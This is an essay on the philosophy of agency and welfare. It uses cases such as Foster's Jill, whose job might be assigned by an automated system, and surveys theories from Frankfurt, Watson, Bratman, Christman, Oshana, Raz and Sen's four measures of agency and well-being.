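# Agency and Welfare: Authorship of Choices and Delegation to Automated Systems

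## The question and its basic terms

Philosophers and economists use agency and welfare as two standards for judging a person's situation. Welfare, often called well-being, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Agency is forming aims and acting on them intentionally, whether or not this benefits the agent. The two usually go together, because people tend to choose what they expect to be good for them. But when someone else decides well on a person's behalf, the person's welfare is served without their exercising agency in that choice. Parents, doctors and officials have long made such decisions, and automated systems now make them too. An automated system is any software that recommends, decides or acts, from programs that follow fixed rules to AI agents.

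In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, the economist James Foster (2010) describes Jill, a recent graduate who has taken up teaching as her vocation. An ordinary assessment would look at the salary, the benefits and the kind of life that teachers lead. Foster also considers three ways she might have come to the job. Her society might regard most occupations as unsuitable for women and have ruled them out before she chose, including civil engineering, the one she preferred (agenda manipulation). People in her small village might have pressed her to go along with the chieftain's preferences (preference manipulation). Or a nameless government functionary might have made the choice for her (choice manipulation). Each would probably leave Jill with a different job from the one she would have chosen freely. But Foster argues that even if the job is the same, the flawed process may change our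 evaluation, because her low autonomy and her exposure to luck and other people's whims detract from an otherwise agreeable result.

An automated system could take the functionary's place, assigning Jill a post based on her school record, her test results and the later careers of thousands of similar graduates. The post might be in civil engineering, which she would have picked herself, or in hydrology, which she had never considered but which will suit her better. This weakens part of Foster's complaint, because a system that applies one rule to everybody and reliably matches people to work they thrive in leaves less to luck and whim than a functionary does. Jill still depends on whoever writes the rule, though, and she still did not choose her post. Has she lost anything by not choosing, and if so, what?

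*Human Rights and Capabilities*, by the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, gives a smaller example in which the answer looks easy. Natasha would choose to go out for the evening, but authoritarian bosses order her to go out anyway. Sen thinks this still violates what he calls the process aspect of her freedom, and that anyone can see this by comparing going out freely with going out under orders. But Natasha's bosses use force. A system that quietly places Jill in a job she likes need not threaten her at all, so it is less obvious that she loses anything.

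### Three theories of welfare

Whether Jill's welfare has fallen depends on what welfare is. Welfare is distinctive in being good *for* somebody, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. A donation to charity may be morally good and help others, but that leaves open whether it is good for the donor. Philosophers usually sort accounts of welfare into hedonist, desire and objective list theories.

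Hedonists hold that welfare consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by its duration and intensity; John Stuart Mill added quality, so that reading Shakespeare could count for more than any amount of animal pleasure. On either view, Jill has lost nothing if the assigned job is as pleasant as the chosen one, and she has gained if it is more pleasant. A hedonist can count her resentment at the assignment, or the satisfaction she would have taken in choosing, but only as feelings, and the resentment never arises if she never learns how she got the post. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person whatever experiences she valued most, such as writing a great novel, without her knowing she was on it. Nozick thought plugging in would be a mistake, because we want to do certain things and to be a certain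 way. His objection applies only partly to Jill, who really does design bridges but did not decide that she would. Hedonists also reply that people get more pleasure from activities they value for their own sake, so the common-sense resistance to the machine may be justified even if only pleasure counts in the end.

Desire theorists hold that a life goes well so far as the person gets what she wants. As the philosopher Chris Heathwood explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014), the desired state of affairs only has to occur; she need not feel anything when it does. Jill wanted to be a civil engineer and now she is one, so at first sight a desire theorist finds no loss either. But if she also wanted to make the choice herself, that desire was not fulfilled, and how much this matters depends on its strength and its kind. Many desire theorists count only desires for things for their own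 sake, so a woman who wants snow in the mountains purely for her ski trip gains nothing from the snow once she has cancelled. On their view, if Jill wanted to choose only because she expected to choose well, she loses nothing when a system chooses better. The hydrology post is relevant to the informed-desire theory, on which the good for us is what we would want if we knew and vividly appreciated all the non-evaluative facts. An informed Jill would want hydrology. Heathwood reports an objection from James Griffin, who says that caviar would not benefit him now, even if he would want it after training his palate. Similarly, Jill may need to learn about hydrology, and come to want it, before she can benefit much from it. Some theorists reply by asking what the informed Jill would want for the actual, uninformed one.

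Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. If a list includes only goods of that sort, the system may well have improved Jill's life in every respect listed. Some lists, including Griffin's, also include autonomy, understood as living one's own life for oneself in an informed and reflective way. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, also assumes that leading our lives on our own terms makes us better off in at least one respect, whatever our attitude to it. On this view, Jill has lost something even if she never minds, although other goods may make up for it. Critics call objective lists élitist because they credit people with benefits those people do not want. One answer is a hybrid theory, which counts an item as a benefit only when it also brings the person pleasure or satisfies a desire. On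 a hybrid theory, Jill would again have lost nothing if she cared nothing for choosing.

### Agency, authorship, autonomy, options and delegation

The word "choice" covers several things that Jill might lack, the most basic of which is agency. Philosophers of action commonly explain agency through intentional action, which they connect closely with acting for a reason. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, a person turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar. Alerting the burglar counts as something she does only because she turns on the light on purpose. By this standard Jill is still an agent after the system places her in an occupation, because she plans projects and carries them out for reasons. She lacks agency only in the decision about which occupation to enter.

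A person has authorship of a choice or a course of life when it comes from her own judgment and values. She can have agency without authorship. A woman whose education deprived her of the ability to question her own attitudes may form aims and pursue them with great skill, and yet, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), her "programmers" govern her. In Foster's village, a milder case, Jill chooses teaching intentionally and for reasons, but the reasons are the chieftain's. Philosophers have several rival theories of what makes a value a person's own.

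Autonomy is self-government, the standing capacity and conditions that make authorship possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sorts the conditions that philosophers propose into two groups. Competency conditions include rational thought, self-control and freedom from systematic self-deception. Authenticity conditions often include the ability to reflect on one's desires and endorse them. Because autonomy is a standing condition, a person can have it and still sometimes do something she is not the author of. The reference article *Autonomy* gives the example of someone who has the full capacity but acts under coercion.

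The idea of an autonomous life is ambiguous in another way that matters whenever a person hands decisions over. It can mean a life in which she goes on making her own decisions, or merely one that she once autonomously chose. Wall illustrates the difference with Mill, who compared polygamous marriage to slavery although he believed that the women entered it freely. These women had autonomously chosen their lives, but their lives were not autonomous in the ongoing sense, which Wall prefers. Wall accepts that autonomous people can make binding commitments, since doing so is an important way of living on one's own terms. But he concludes that a person can give up only so much control over her decisions and still lead an autonomous life.

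A person's option set consists of the alternatives open to her when she chooses. Foster's agenda manipulation alters this set, and most of his paper is about how to rank option sets by the freedom they offer. A person can have the capacities for autonomy but lack adequate options. Wall borrows from the philosopher Joseph Raz the example of a man who has fallen into a pit. If he fell by bad luck, his mind may be sound and nobody controls him, but he has only trivial things to choose between and cannot lead his life on his own terms. Wall also describes a person who deliberates over several options, picks the one she thinks best, and then learns that it was the only one she ever had. She used her own judgment, but after discovering the mistake she thinks her decision lacked something, because the outcome would have been the same whatever she decided.

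Delegation means giving another person or a system the authority to decide or act on one's behalf. A system that places Jill without asking her has received no authority from her, so the original case is not one of delegation. Suppose instead that she distrusts her own knowledge of the job market, looks into how the system works, and asks it to choose. The system still selects the job, but she decides to let it do so. On the account of agency in *Personal Autonomy*, an agent has to treat her own judgment about what to do as authoritative, but that judgment may simply be that she should follow somebody else's command or advice. A person can therefore delegate a choice without losing her authorship. Whether she keeps it when she delegates many choices over many years is harder to say. Wall's distinction suggests why, since each decision to delegate could be her own even though she decides very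 little in the life that results.

Welfare can vary independently of all of these. Wall imagines someone with hardly any significant options who happens to lead the kind of life she wants. She does well although she has decided almost nothing. He also mentions a patient who refuses life-sustaining treatment even though receiving it would clearly be in her best overall interests. Her decision is autonomous but leaves her worse off.

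### Three questions about Jill

Arguments over cases like Jill's often fail to separate three questions: whether agency differs from welfare, whether it has value of its own, and whether that value can outweigh welfare. Sen's *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, his Dewey Lectures of 1984, treats well-being and agency as two perspectives on a person, neither of which can subsume the other. People have reason to adopt goals besides their own well-being, as Frontline's *Capabilities, freedom and human development* notes in its outline of Sen's scheme. For example, a campaigner who ruins her health for a cause may achieve everything she set out to do. Agency could still be a part of welfare, even if the two are different things. Objective list theorists say this of knowledge, which they count as one of the things welfare is made of.

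The difference between agency and welfare also does not show that agency is valuable in itself. Welfarists hold that well-being is the only value. They can accept that agency and welfare are distinct and still hold that deciding for oneself is valuable only because it is useful, since people tend to know their own lives best. Their opponents may hold that agency is good in itself as one ingredient of welfare. Or they may hold that its value lies outside welfare, as people do who think a physician must respect a patient's refusal even when treatment would be best for her. The engineering version of Jill's case bears on this dispute because the job is the same either way, so anyone who thinks the system has taken something from her cannot point to a worse job. But the case does not isolate agency perfectly. A reader may be imagining that Jill will resent the assignment, or that a system which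 placed her once will place her again with a worse result, and a welfarist can explain both worries in terms of well-being.

In the hydrology version, the value of choosing has to be weighed against the value of a better job. When the two jobs are equal, losing even a tiny value in choosing leaves Jill worse off, so a person can be certain that she lost something in the first version and still think that she came out ahead in the second. How much better the post must be depends on how much choosing is worth. Some people would refuse to weigh the two at all. If they take the physician's duty as their model, they think of agency as something that others must respect, and they will say that the system should not have placed Jill however large the gain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory of welfare has no direct moral implications by itself, and a person can combine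 a highly élitist view of what is good for people with a strict ban on paternalism, that is, on interfering with people for their own good. Such a person could consistently say that Jill is better off in hydrology and that nobody had any right to put her there.

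## Intentional choice under constraint, and what makes it one's own

Jill can still act intentionally in a job that somebody else picked for her. Modern accounts of intentional action draw most on two works, Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) and Donald Davidson's essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). On both accounts, a person with very little say over her life can act intentionally.

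### Acting for a reason

Anscombe proposed that an action is intentional when the question "Why?" applies to it, where "Why?" is a request for the person's reason. In her main example, a man pumps poisoned water into the tank of a house. He moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to fill the tank, and fills the tank to poison the people in the house. The pump also clicks out a rhythm as he works. If someone asks why he is beating out that rhythm, he may answer that he didn't know he was, and then the question does not apply. So an action can be intentional under one description ("filling the tank") and unintentional under another ("beating out a rhythm").

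The same goes for Jill when the villagers press her to become a teacher. She takes the job intentionally under the description "doing useful work". Her action also fits the description "doing what the chieftain wants", though she may never think of it that way.

Anscombe also thought that people know what they are doing without having to observe themselves. She imagines a man who goes round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows him, listing everything he takes. If the detective's list does not match the basket, the mistake is in the list, but if the shopper's list does not match, the mistake is in what the shopper did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if a person had to observe herself to find out what she was doing, her behaviour would not count as her action. Davidson doubted that a person's knowledge of what he is doing has to be complete. A man who presses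 hard on a pad as he writes may be trying to make ten legible carbon copies without knowing whether the tenth is coming through. If it does, he has made ten copies intentionally, though he does know that he is writing and what he is trying to do.

Davidson explained acting for a reason in terms of a desire and a belief. A woman flips a switch because she wants light and believes the switch will provide it. She could have this desire and belief and still flip the switch for some other reason, so Davidson added that they must cause the action. He later found a difficulty that he did not claim to have solved. A climber wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hand slips open. His desire and belief caused his grip to loosen, but he did not loosen it intentionally. The desire and belief must cause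 the action in the right way, and philosophers still disagree about what that way is.

Michael Bratman thinks that desires and beliefs alone don't explain how adults routinely settle matters in advance. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he treats intentions as parts of plans. Suppose Jill decides in March to start work in another city in September. Her intention gives her problems to solve, such as finding a flat, and rules out conflicting options, such as a job at home that runs until Christmas. Unless something changes, she does not reopen the question every morning. The plan is partial, and she fills in the details as September approaches. Bratman thinks we need such plans because we have little time to deliberate and have to coordinate with other people and with our own later selves.

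An intention constrains Jill only loosely, because she can always reconsider, unlike someone who has put the alternative out of reach in advance. Critics have asked how an intention could constrain her at all. If it was foolish to take the job, then deciding to take it cannot give her a new reason to look for a flat, because otherwise people could create reasons just by making up their minds. Bratman agrees. He treats the intention as the background against which she weighs her other reasons, not as one more reason for going, and if the plan is foolish, she should give it up.

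### What constraint takes away

In the third book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle discusses a captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm. Nobody throws goods away for its own sake, but any sensible person will do it to save himself and his crew. Aristotle calls such actions mixed and thinks they are closer to voluntary ones, because the captain chooses the action at the time and the movement of his limbs begins in him. By contrast, a man whom the wind carries off contributes nothing to where he ends up.

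The captain dislikes both of his options and would rather have had calm weather, just as most shoppers would rather have more money. But he judges that lives matter more than cargo and acts on that judgment, so the choice is his own. Scarcity alone therefore doesn't stop a person from being the author of a choice. If it did, nobody would be the author of any choice, because everyone chooses from limited options.

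John Locke describes a man who is carried, fast asleep, into a room with someone he longs to see, and locked in. He wakes up, is delighted with the company and stays. Locke says that he stays willingly, although he is not free to leave. If Anscombe asked him why he was still there, he would mention his friend and not the lock. So a person can do something intentionally and gladly even when he could not have avoided it. But Locke's example covers only a short stay. If the door stayed locked for forty years, the man might stay happily and willingly throughout, and he would still have had no part in deciding to spend his life in that room.

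Joseph Raz's examples in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) concern whole lives. The man in the pit has plenty of options, but they are all trivial, such as whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his left ear. The hounded woman shares a small desert island with a fierce carnivorous animal that never stops hunting her. Staying alive takes all her stamina, ingenuity and willpower, and she never gets the chance to do or even think about anything except how to escape. She makes plans and carries them out with great skill, and her life depends on her decisions. Raz still denies that she leads an autonomous life, because the need to survive dictates everything she does.

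At any given moment, the woman hounded by the animal is in much the same position as Aristotle's captain. But the captain chose to go to sea, and his emergency ends. If he survives, he can decide whether to sail again, while the woman will never have any aim except the one the animal forces on her. Need prevents authorship when it takes up so much of a person's life that she has nothing left to shape. This is a matter of degree, so someone who works two jobs to keep her children housed may resemble the captain in good months and the hounded woman in bad ones.

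People can also lose options when their way of life ends. In *Towards a Horizontal Theory of Autonomy*, Whittingham argues that a person can lack autonomy because she lacks a rich enough set of norms within which to make decisions and build a life. Whittingham takes an example from Jonathan Lear's study of the Crow nation of North America, whose culture collapsed after European settlers moved in. A young Crow man might have kept his strength and courage, but he could no longer set out to become a great warrior, because the practices that gave that aim its meaning had gone.

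### Part author of a life

Raz calls an autonomous person the part author of her own life. She is only part author because nobody chooses her parents, her native language or the century she lives in. In *Autonomy as Non‐alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics*, Enoch (2022) contrasts the part-author of a life story with someone who is merely its passive protagonist. He assumes that self-direction makes a life better, other things being equal.

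*The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) lists Raz's three conditions for this kind of life as appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. The mental abilities include enough rationality to plan and to work out the means to one's goals. An adequate range must include both options that affect the whole course of a life and options that matter only briefly. Neither the man in the pit, whose options are all trivial, nor the hounded woman, whose options are all momentous, has such a range. Davradou and Wood suggest that the need for an adequate range also supports environmental conservation.

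Independence means freedom from coercion and manipulation. Coercion usually removes options or makes them worse, while manipulation can leave options unchanged and distort how a person reaches decisions or forms preferences. Raz thinks that both subject one person's will to another's, so it matters to him who or what closed off an option. If a landslide blocks the only road to Jill's engineering college, she loses an option. If her neighbours threaten to beat her for taking that road, she loses the same option and also comes under their control. Aristotle groups the captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm with a man who does something shameful because a tyrant is holding his family. On Raz's account the two differ because only the second is subject to another person's will, even if they have equally few options and equally good reasons for acting. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025)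 argues that this makes the account deeply relational, perhaps more so than other readers have appreciated.

Critics have mostly objected to what Raz says about bad options. Raz holds that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue the good, and that immoral options add nothing to its value. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that both claims are too strong. Wall argues that some people may need access to immoral options to have an adequate option set at all. For example, an accountant who has never had a chance to cheat keeps honest books, but she has never had to choose honesty. Wall would also replace Raz's standard of adequacy with optimality, and he thinks that both standards demand much more than people usually suppose. He sees no plausible case for providing everyone in a society with an option set that meets either.

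### Desires about desires

A person can meet Raz's conditions over her life as a whole and still do particular things that are not her own. The usual example is addiction. Harry Frankfurt proposed the most influential account of such cases in 1971. He was writing about free will and personhood, and others then took up his ideas as a theory of autonomy. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire about one's desires. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who wants to crave a drug so that he can understand his patients, but who has no wish to take it. A person has a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to move her to act. Roughly, an action is a person's own when it comes from the desire she wants to act on.

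Frankfurt's theory works best for an addict who hates his addiction. He wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win, though it never does. By Davidson's standard his drug-taking is intentional, since he wants the drug, knows how to get it and acts for that reason. Frankfurt can explain why the man still says he takes it against his will. He has sided with his desire to refrain, so his desire for the drug moves him like an outside force. Another addict might welcome his craving and take steps to renew it if it faded. Frankfurt denies that this man's will is free, because the craving would move him even if he wanted it not to. But he thinks the man takes the drug of his own free will, because he has made the craving his own.

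Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order volition is only another desire. Adding it to the addict's conflicting desires does not explain why it should count as more his own than the others. He might be as indifferent to his second-order desires as some addicts are to their cravings. If he needs a third-order desire to back up the second, he will need a fourth to back up the third, a problem known as the regress objection. Frankfurt had already argued that a person can end the series by committing herself decisively to a desire, but Watson thought it arbitrary to stop there.

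Frankfurt then made two further attempts to stop the regress. *Autonomy* describes his idea of a wholehearted commitment, which a person makes without reservation when she sees no reason to go on deliberating. Similarly, someone who has checked a sum and is confident of the answer can stop checking without being arbitrary. Later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he appealed to satisfaction, meaning that the person feels no restlessness or resistance towards what moves her. This stops the regress, because an absence of resistance needs no further desire to support it. But people also stop resisting because they are exhausted or depressed, as Bratman pointed out, and it would be odd to say that depression makes a desire more truly one's own.

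Requiring wholeheartedness may also exclude too many people. *Autonomy* reports Edwina Barvosa-Carter's argument that ambivalence is unavoidable in many decisions, especially for people of mixed race who have inherited conflicting values and traditions. Such a person may think hard about a choice and never feel wholehearted about it, but it seems wrong to conclude that the choice was not hers.

Another way to end the regress would be to find an attitude that no agent could disown. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the only candidate is the desire to govern oneself, an idea Christine Korsgaard has defended in a Kantian form. But if that desire motivates everything an agent does, it also motivates the unwilling addict's actions, so it cannot distinguish them from those of people who govern themselves.

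### Values and policies

Watson proposes that a person's actions are her own when they come from her values. He separates what someone wants from what she thinks worth wanting. In his example, a squash player who is losing badly suddenly wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. He sees nothing good in the injury, not even a small good that other considerations outweigh. Watson calls the considerations behind a person's judgments about what to do her valuational system, and the considerations that actually move her her motivational system. She acts freely when the two agree. If the squash player hit his opponent, he would be acting on a desire that conflicts with his values.

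This account deals with the regress better than Frankfurt's does. Watson says that people deliberating about what to do usually ask which course of action is most worth taking, not which of their desires should win, and their answer produces a desire to act on it. A person can reject any one of her values, but only on the basis of others that she keeps. If she rejected all of them, she would have no point of view from which to reject them, so her values don't depend on a higher desire for approval.

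Watson can also explain how an upbringing may conflict with a person's values. Someone taught as a child that divorce is always wrong may still recoil from it when she no longer sees any justification for staying in her marriage. She may feel guilty and use moral language, but on Watson's view her aversion does not express her values. The same could be true of Jill if she took up teaching out of habitual deference to the chieftain's wishes but saw nothing in them that deserved deference.

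But people sometimes stand behind an action that they do not judge best. Frankfurt describes a mother who concludes that she ought to give up her child for adoption and then finds that she cannot do it. She may not regret putting her need for the relationship first, and it seems perverse to say that keeping the child was not really her doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about weakness of will. A person who takes another drink against her better judgment does not govern herself well, but we usually still hold her accountable. Watson later conceded that his early view was too rationalistic. Frankfurt, as Whittingham explains, came to locate the self in what a person loves, and he thought that love limits what she can will. On this later view, the mother's inability to give up her child reflects her own commitments.

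Bratman looks for the person's point of view in her plans. He defines a self-governing policy as a standing intention about which desires to treat as reasons when deliberating. A man with a quick temper might have a policy of giving no weight to his wish for revenge. The wish will still come back, and may be strong, but he does not count it as a reason. Bratman thinks such policies represent a person's point of view because they tie together what she does at different times, and this continuity is part of what makes her the same person over the years. Their authority comes from this role, so they do not need the backing of a higher policy. Bratman also requires that the person be satisfied with the policy, meaning that it does not conflict with her other self-governing policies.

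Policies are most useful when values do not settle a question. In Jean-Paul Sartre's example, a young man in occupied France must either stay with his mother or leave to join the Free French. He may see great value in both and be unable to rank them. If he decides to give his mother's needs priority from now on, he has taken a stand that his value judgments did not determine. Watson's theory explains little about what he has added. On Bratman's theory, he has adopted a policy that will shape many later decisions, and he can reasonably call it his own even though he might have chosen differently.

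The main objection is that a person can govern herself while breaking with her plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that she can abandon or change them, and even reject the long-term values behind them. A woman who abruptly quits a secure career, against a policy she has held for twenty years, may be more in charge of her life that day than ever before. Bratman can answer that he is describing one strong form of self-government and does not claim it is the only one. This seems right, but it means his theory can show only that she lacked the kind of authorship he describes, not that she lacked authorship altogether.

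### How a person came to want it

Frankfurt, Watson and Bratman all look at how a person's attitudes fit together at the time she acts. Suppose a hypnotist gives someone a desire and a second-order volition in favour of it. *Autonomy* notes that because the two fit together, a hierarchical theory such as Frankfurt's cannot distinguish her from a person who governs herself. Watson's and Bratman's theories have the same problem, since a hypnotist could presumably plant values and policies too.

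Alfred Mele sharpened this objection with a thought experiment about two academics. Ann works extremely hard because over many years she has come to value philosophy above almost everything. Beth is just as talented but cares about other things. Their dean wants more publications, so he has brainwashers study Ann and secretly give Beth the same values overnight. Beth now works as hard as Ann. On reflection, she approves of her new life, and she wants no other. If authorship depends only on how a person's attitudes are arranged now, Ann's and Beth's actions are equally their own, but most people who hear the story think they are not.

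Frankfurt accepts the conclusion that others reject, because he thinks it does not matter how someone came by her desires if she identifies with them now. He says that if another person had deliberately caused the willing addict's addiction, both of them could be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. This is less strange than it sounds, because nobody creates her own first values. Ann got hers from parents and teachers she did not choose. A critic who objects to Beth's case has to explain what the brainwashers did that Ann's parents and teachers did not.

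On John Christman's historical account, a desire is a person's own only if she would not reject it after reflecting on how she acquired it. Her reflection must be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception and of influences, such as hypnosis, that would stop her from thinking properly. Beth might well be horrified to learn about the dean and want her old values back, while Ann can look back at her teachers without wanting to disown anything. Unlike Frankfurt's theory, Christman's gives a reason for treating the two women differently, and it does not require anyone to have created herself from nothing.

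Christman's test runs into trouble when a person likes what she has become but hates how it happened. A pianist whose father forced her to practise for six hours a day may condemn everything he did and still love playing. It would be harsh to tell her that the love is not hers. Christman later shifted the emphasis to whether a person feels alienated from the desire itself in light of its history. The pianist can pass that test, but so might Beth, if the brainwashing was so thorough that she feels only gratitude when she hears about the dean. A defender could reply that her gratitude was also implanted and so should not count as evidence. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it is very hard to say which kinds of reasoning undermine autonomy without already relying on an idea of what it is to think for oneself. This may not matter much in Beth's case, since a secret overnight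 operation clearly undermines autonomy on almost any view. It matters more for a girl whose village has taught her since infancy to defer to men, because she will use the habits of thought she learned there when she reflects on how she learned them.

### Other people's power

Philosophers who hold relational views of autonomy start from people like this girl. Feminist writers disagreed about whether autonomy was worth keeping as an ideal, since many of them associated it with a self-sufficient man. Relational theorists wanted to keep the ideal and give up the individualism (Baumann 2008). The milder relational views make a causal claim that few philosophers would deny, which is that people need others to develop judgment and self-trust. *Autonomy* cites Marilyn Friedman's remark that a person with an ordinary social upbringing could still autonomously choose to be a hermit. Paul Benson goes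 a little further and requires that the person regard herself as worthy to act. This would exclude someone so submissive that she does not think her own view counts, but it leaves open what a person with self-respect may value.

Marina Oshana holds that autonomy consists partly in a person's social relations. In her view, a person is autonomous only if she actually controls her circumstances. She must be able to reflect, have a reasonable range of options, and be able to pursue values that differ from those of the people with power over her without serious risk of reprisal. A person can therefore lack autonomy even if nothing is wrong with her desires, their history or her reasoning.

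Oshana's strongest example is a hypothetical woman who, after careful thought and out of religious conviction, takes up a life in which her husband decides where she goes, whom she sees and what she may read. She wants to want this life, it accords with her values and policies, and she does not reject any of it when she reflects on how she came to it. She therefore passes every test that Frankfurt, Watson, Bratman and Christman set. But her husband controls her life, and she could do nothing about it if she changed her mind. Oshana concludes that she is not autonomous, even though she chose this life voluntarily.

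The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the usual objection. If nobody who freely and rationally chooses to live under another's command can count as autonomous, the concept seems to apply only to ways of life that a certain political outlook approves of. A monk who vows obedience to his abbot, or a career soldier, might also fail Oshana's test. In practice, officials may also take a theorist's denial that this woman is autonomous as permission to overrule her, because respect for a person's autonomy normally protects her from interference for her own good.

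Relational theorists have answers to both points. Fabian Freyenhagen, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, argues that a theory with some values built in can still suit a liberal society if reasonable people with different outlooks could all accept those values. As for the practical worry, the problem under Oshana's test is the woman's situation, and saying that her husband has too much power does not insult her mind. The obvious remedy is to give her a way out, and officials who took over her decisions would only put her under someone else's control.

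Wall's distinction between autonomously choosing a life and living autonomously in it accounts for much of this disagreement. Christman's test is a sensible way to tell whether the woman authored her decision to enter this life. Oshana seems right that whether she continues to govern herself depends on what she can do afterwards. But the decision and the life cannot always be separated so clearly, because after twenty years of obedience a woman may no longer be able to imagine refusing. If so, her approval is weaker evidence of what she values than the approval she gave at the start.

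### Letting someone else decide

Suppose Jill asks her aunt, who spent thirty years in engineering, to pick a job for her and promises to take whatever she picks. The aunt picks hydrology, and Jill accepts. Jill's request and acceptance are both intentional, and she can give a reason for them, which is that her aunt knows the field. But if someone asks why she chose hydrology over bridges, she can only say that her aunt did. In Bratman's terms, Jill has made a partial plan and left her aunt to fill in the most important part.

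For Frankfurt, the arrangement is Jill's own if she wants to act on her wish to defer and has no reservations about it. It doesn't matter to him whether the wish comes from good sense or laziness. Watson would ask whether she thinks deferring is worth doing. If she trusts her aunt's judgment on this subject more than her own, her deference flows from her values. But if she defers only because she would feel guilty about disappointing an older relative, and sees no merit in that guilt, then her upbringing has moved her and she has not done what she most values. On Bratman's later theory, it matters whether she has a policy of giving her aunt's opinion decisive weight in matters of work. Such a policy can be a way of running her own life, though it may conflict with another of her policies, such as making her own mistakes.

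Christman would ask how Jill came to trust her aunt. Her aunt may have earned that trust through years of good advice. If she instead spent those years telling Jill that she is hopeless at decisions, the result would be the same deference, but Jill might well disown it if she saw how it came about. Christman's test is harder to apply when the deference grows. Jill might next ask her aunt to choose where she lives, then whom she marries, and approve at every stage of how she came to trust her. *Autonomy* mentions that Christman's theory has difficulty with people who freely give up their autonomy. Jill would be one of them, since there may be nothing wrong with how her desires formed even though she now decides almost nothing.

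Raz can say more about this because he is concerned with lives as well as choices. Someone who is part author of her life may leave some decisions to other people. Handing over the choice of a first job need not threaten Jill's authorship if she still has worthwhile decisions to make and her aunt neither threatens nor deceives her. If she hands over nearly everything, she begins to resemble the man in the pit, with only small matters left to decide, even though she chose her situation and could perhaps reverse it.

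Oshana would check whether Jill could get out of the arrangement. If Jill can turn down the hydrology post, or leave it after a year without losing much, she keeps control of her working life even though her aunt does the choosing. If the aunt also owns Jill's flat and would evict her for refusing, Jill lacks that control, however happy she is with the post. If the aunt could evict her but is too kind to do it, Jill still depends on her aunt's goodwill, and Oshana would count that against Jill's autonomy too. Frankfurt would not, provided Jill was satisfied with the arrangement.

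## Why Sen and the Kantians keep agency apart from welfare

If Jill's aunt chooses well, Jill ends up with a good job but has done little to bring it about. A full description of her situation has to include both facts. Sen worked out a way to record them separately in his 1984 Dewey Lectures, published in the *Journal of Philosophy* in April 1985. The first of the three lectures is about what kinds of information a moral judgment should draw on. Utilitarians admit only facts about how much utility people have, which Sen thought leaves out too much. The second lecture is mainly about well-being and the third about agency.

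### Two aspects and four measures

Sen regards each person both under an agency aspect, as "a doer and a judge", and under a well-being aspect, as a beneficiary whose interests others have to consider. In *Reasoning about Development*, Wells (2013) compares this to an astronomer's use of polarising filters on a telescope. One filter makes a certain class of stars easier to examine, but using it doesn't require the astronomer to throw the others away.

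Sen also distinguishes what a person achieves from what she is free to achieve. Her well-being achievement consists of what he calls functionings, such as being well nourished, being happy and taking part in community life. Her well-being freedom, or capability, is all the combinations of functionings she could choose. Agency achievement is her success in pursuing her considered goals. Keleher (2014) points out in *Sen and Nussbaum* that these may be anything from good nutrition to a sports car or the demise of her enemies, provided she has chosen them for herself. Agency freedom is her freedom to pursue whatever goals she thinks important.

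In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), Sen gives the example of a doctor who is willing to sacrifice her own well-being to work in a desperately poor country but lacks the means to get there. Then her income rises. Suppose she goes, and the work exhausts her and damages her health.

| Measure | What it records | The doctor, once her income has risen and she has gone abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being achievement | How well her own life is going | Falls, because she is exhausted and often ill |
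| Well-being freedom | The good lives open to her | Rises, because she could have stayed and lived more comfortably |
| Agency achievement | Her success in pursuing her goals, whatever they are | Rises, because she treats the patients she wanted to treat |
| Agency freedom | Her freedom to bring about whatever she has reason to value | Rises, because she can now afford to go |

Someone who knew only about the doctor's health would conclude that the extra income had harmed her. The same circumstances can also increase one of the two freedoms and reduce the other. Suppose two doctors are equally dedicated, but one lives in a town with an epidemic and the other lives a thousand miles away with no way to get there. The first has more freedom to do what they both care about, but less freedom to stay healthy.

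Sen counts the options a person turns down towards her well-being as well as her agency. Wells uses Sen's four measures to describe Gandhi's 1932 fast against untouchability and a British plan for separate electorates. Gandhi was poorly nourished, but he was free to eat. A man starving in a famine might be in the same physical state without that freedom, and Keleher explains that Sen regards the person who fasts as better off. Most economists do not count the rejected options. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, complains that they value a consumer's budget set only for the bundle he picks from it.

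Sen also defines agency achievement broadly. Keleher imagines someone who wants peace in two countries but takes part in the peace process in only one. If both wars end, Sen would say she has "realized agency success" in both, but "instrumental agency success" only where she played a part. Keleher objects that peace in the other country does not measure her success as an agent, because she played no part in it. The objection seems right if agency means acting on one's aims. Sen's broad usage is even more surprising given that, as Pettit (2001) reports, G. A. Cohen accused him of the opposite fault, an "athletic" image of the person.

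In the doctor's case, agency and well-being move in opposite directions, so they must be different concepts. As in Jill's case, this leaves open whether agency has value of its own, since a welfarist can say that the doctor's journey was good because her patients recovered. Some of the evidence for the importance of agency in poor countries leaves the same question open. Hicks (2004), in *Inequalities, Agency, and Well-being*, notes that Sen values the agency of poor women both for itself and because it improves other people's lives, especially their children's, but a welfarist can value it for the second reason alone.

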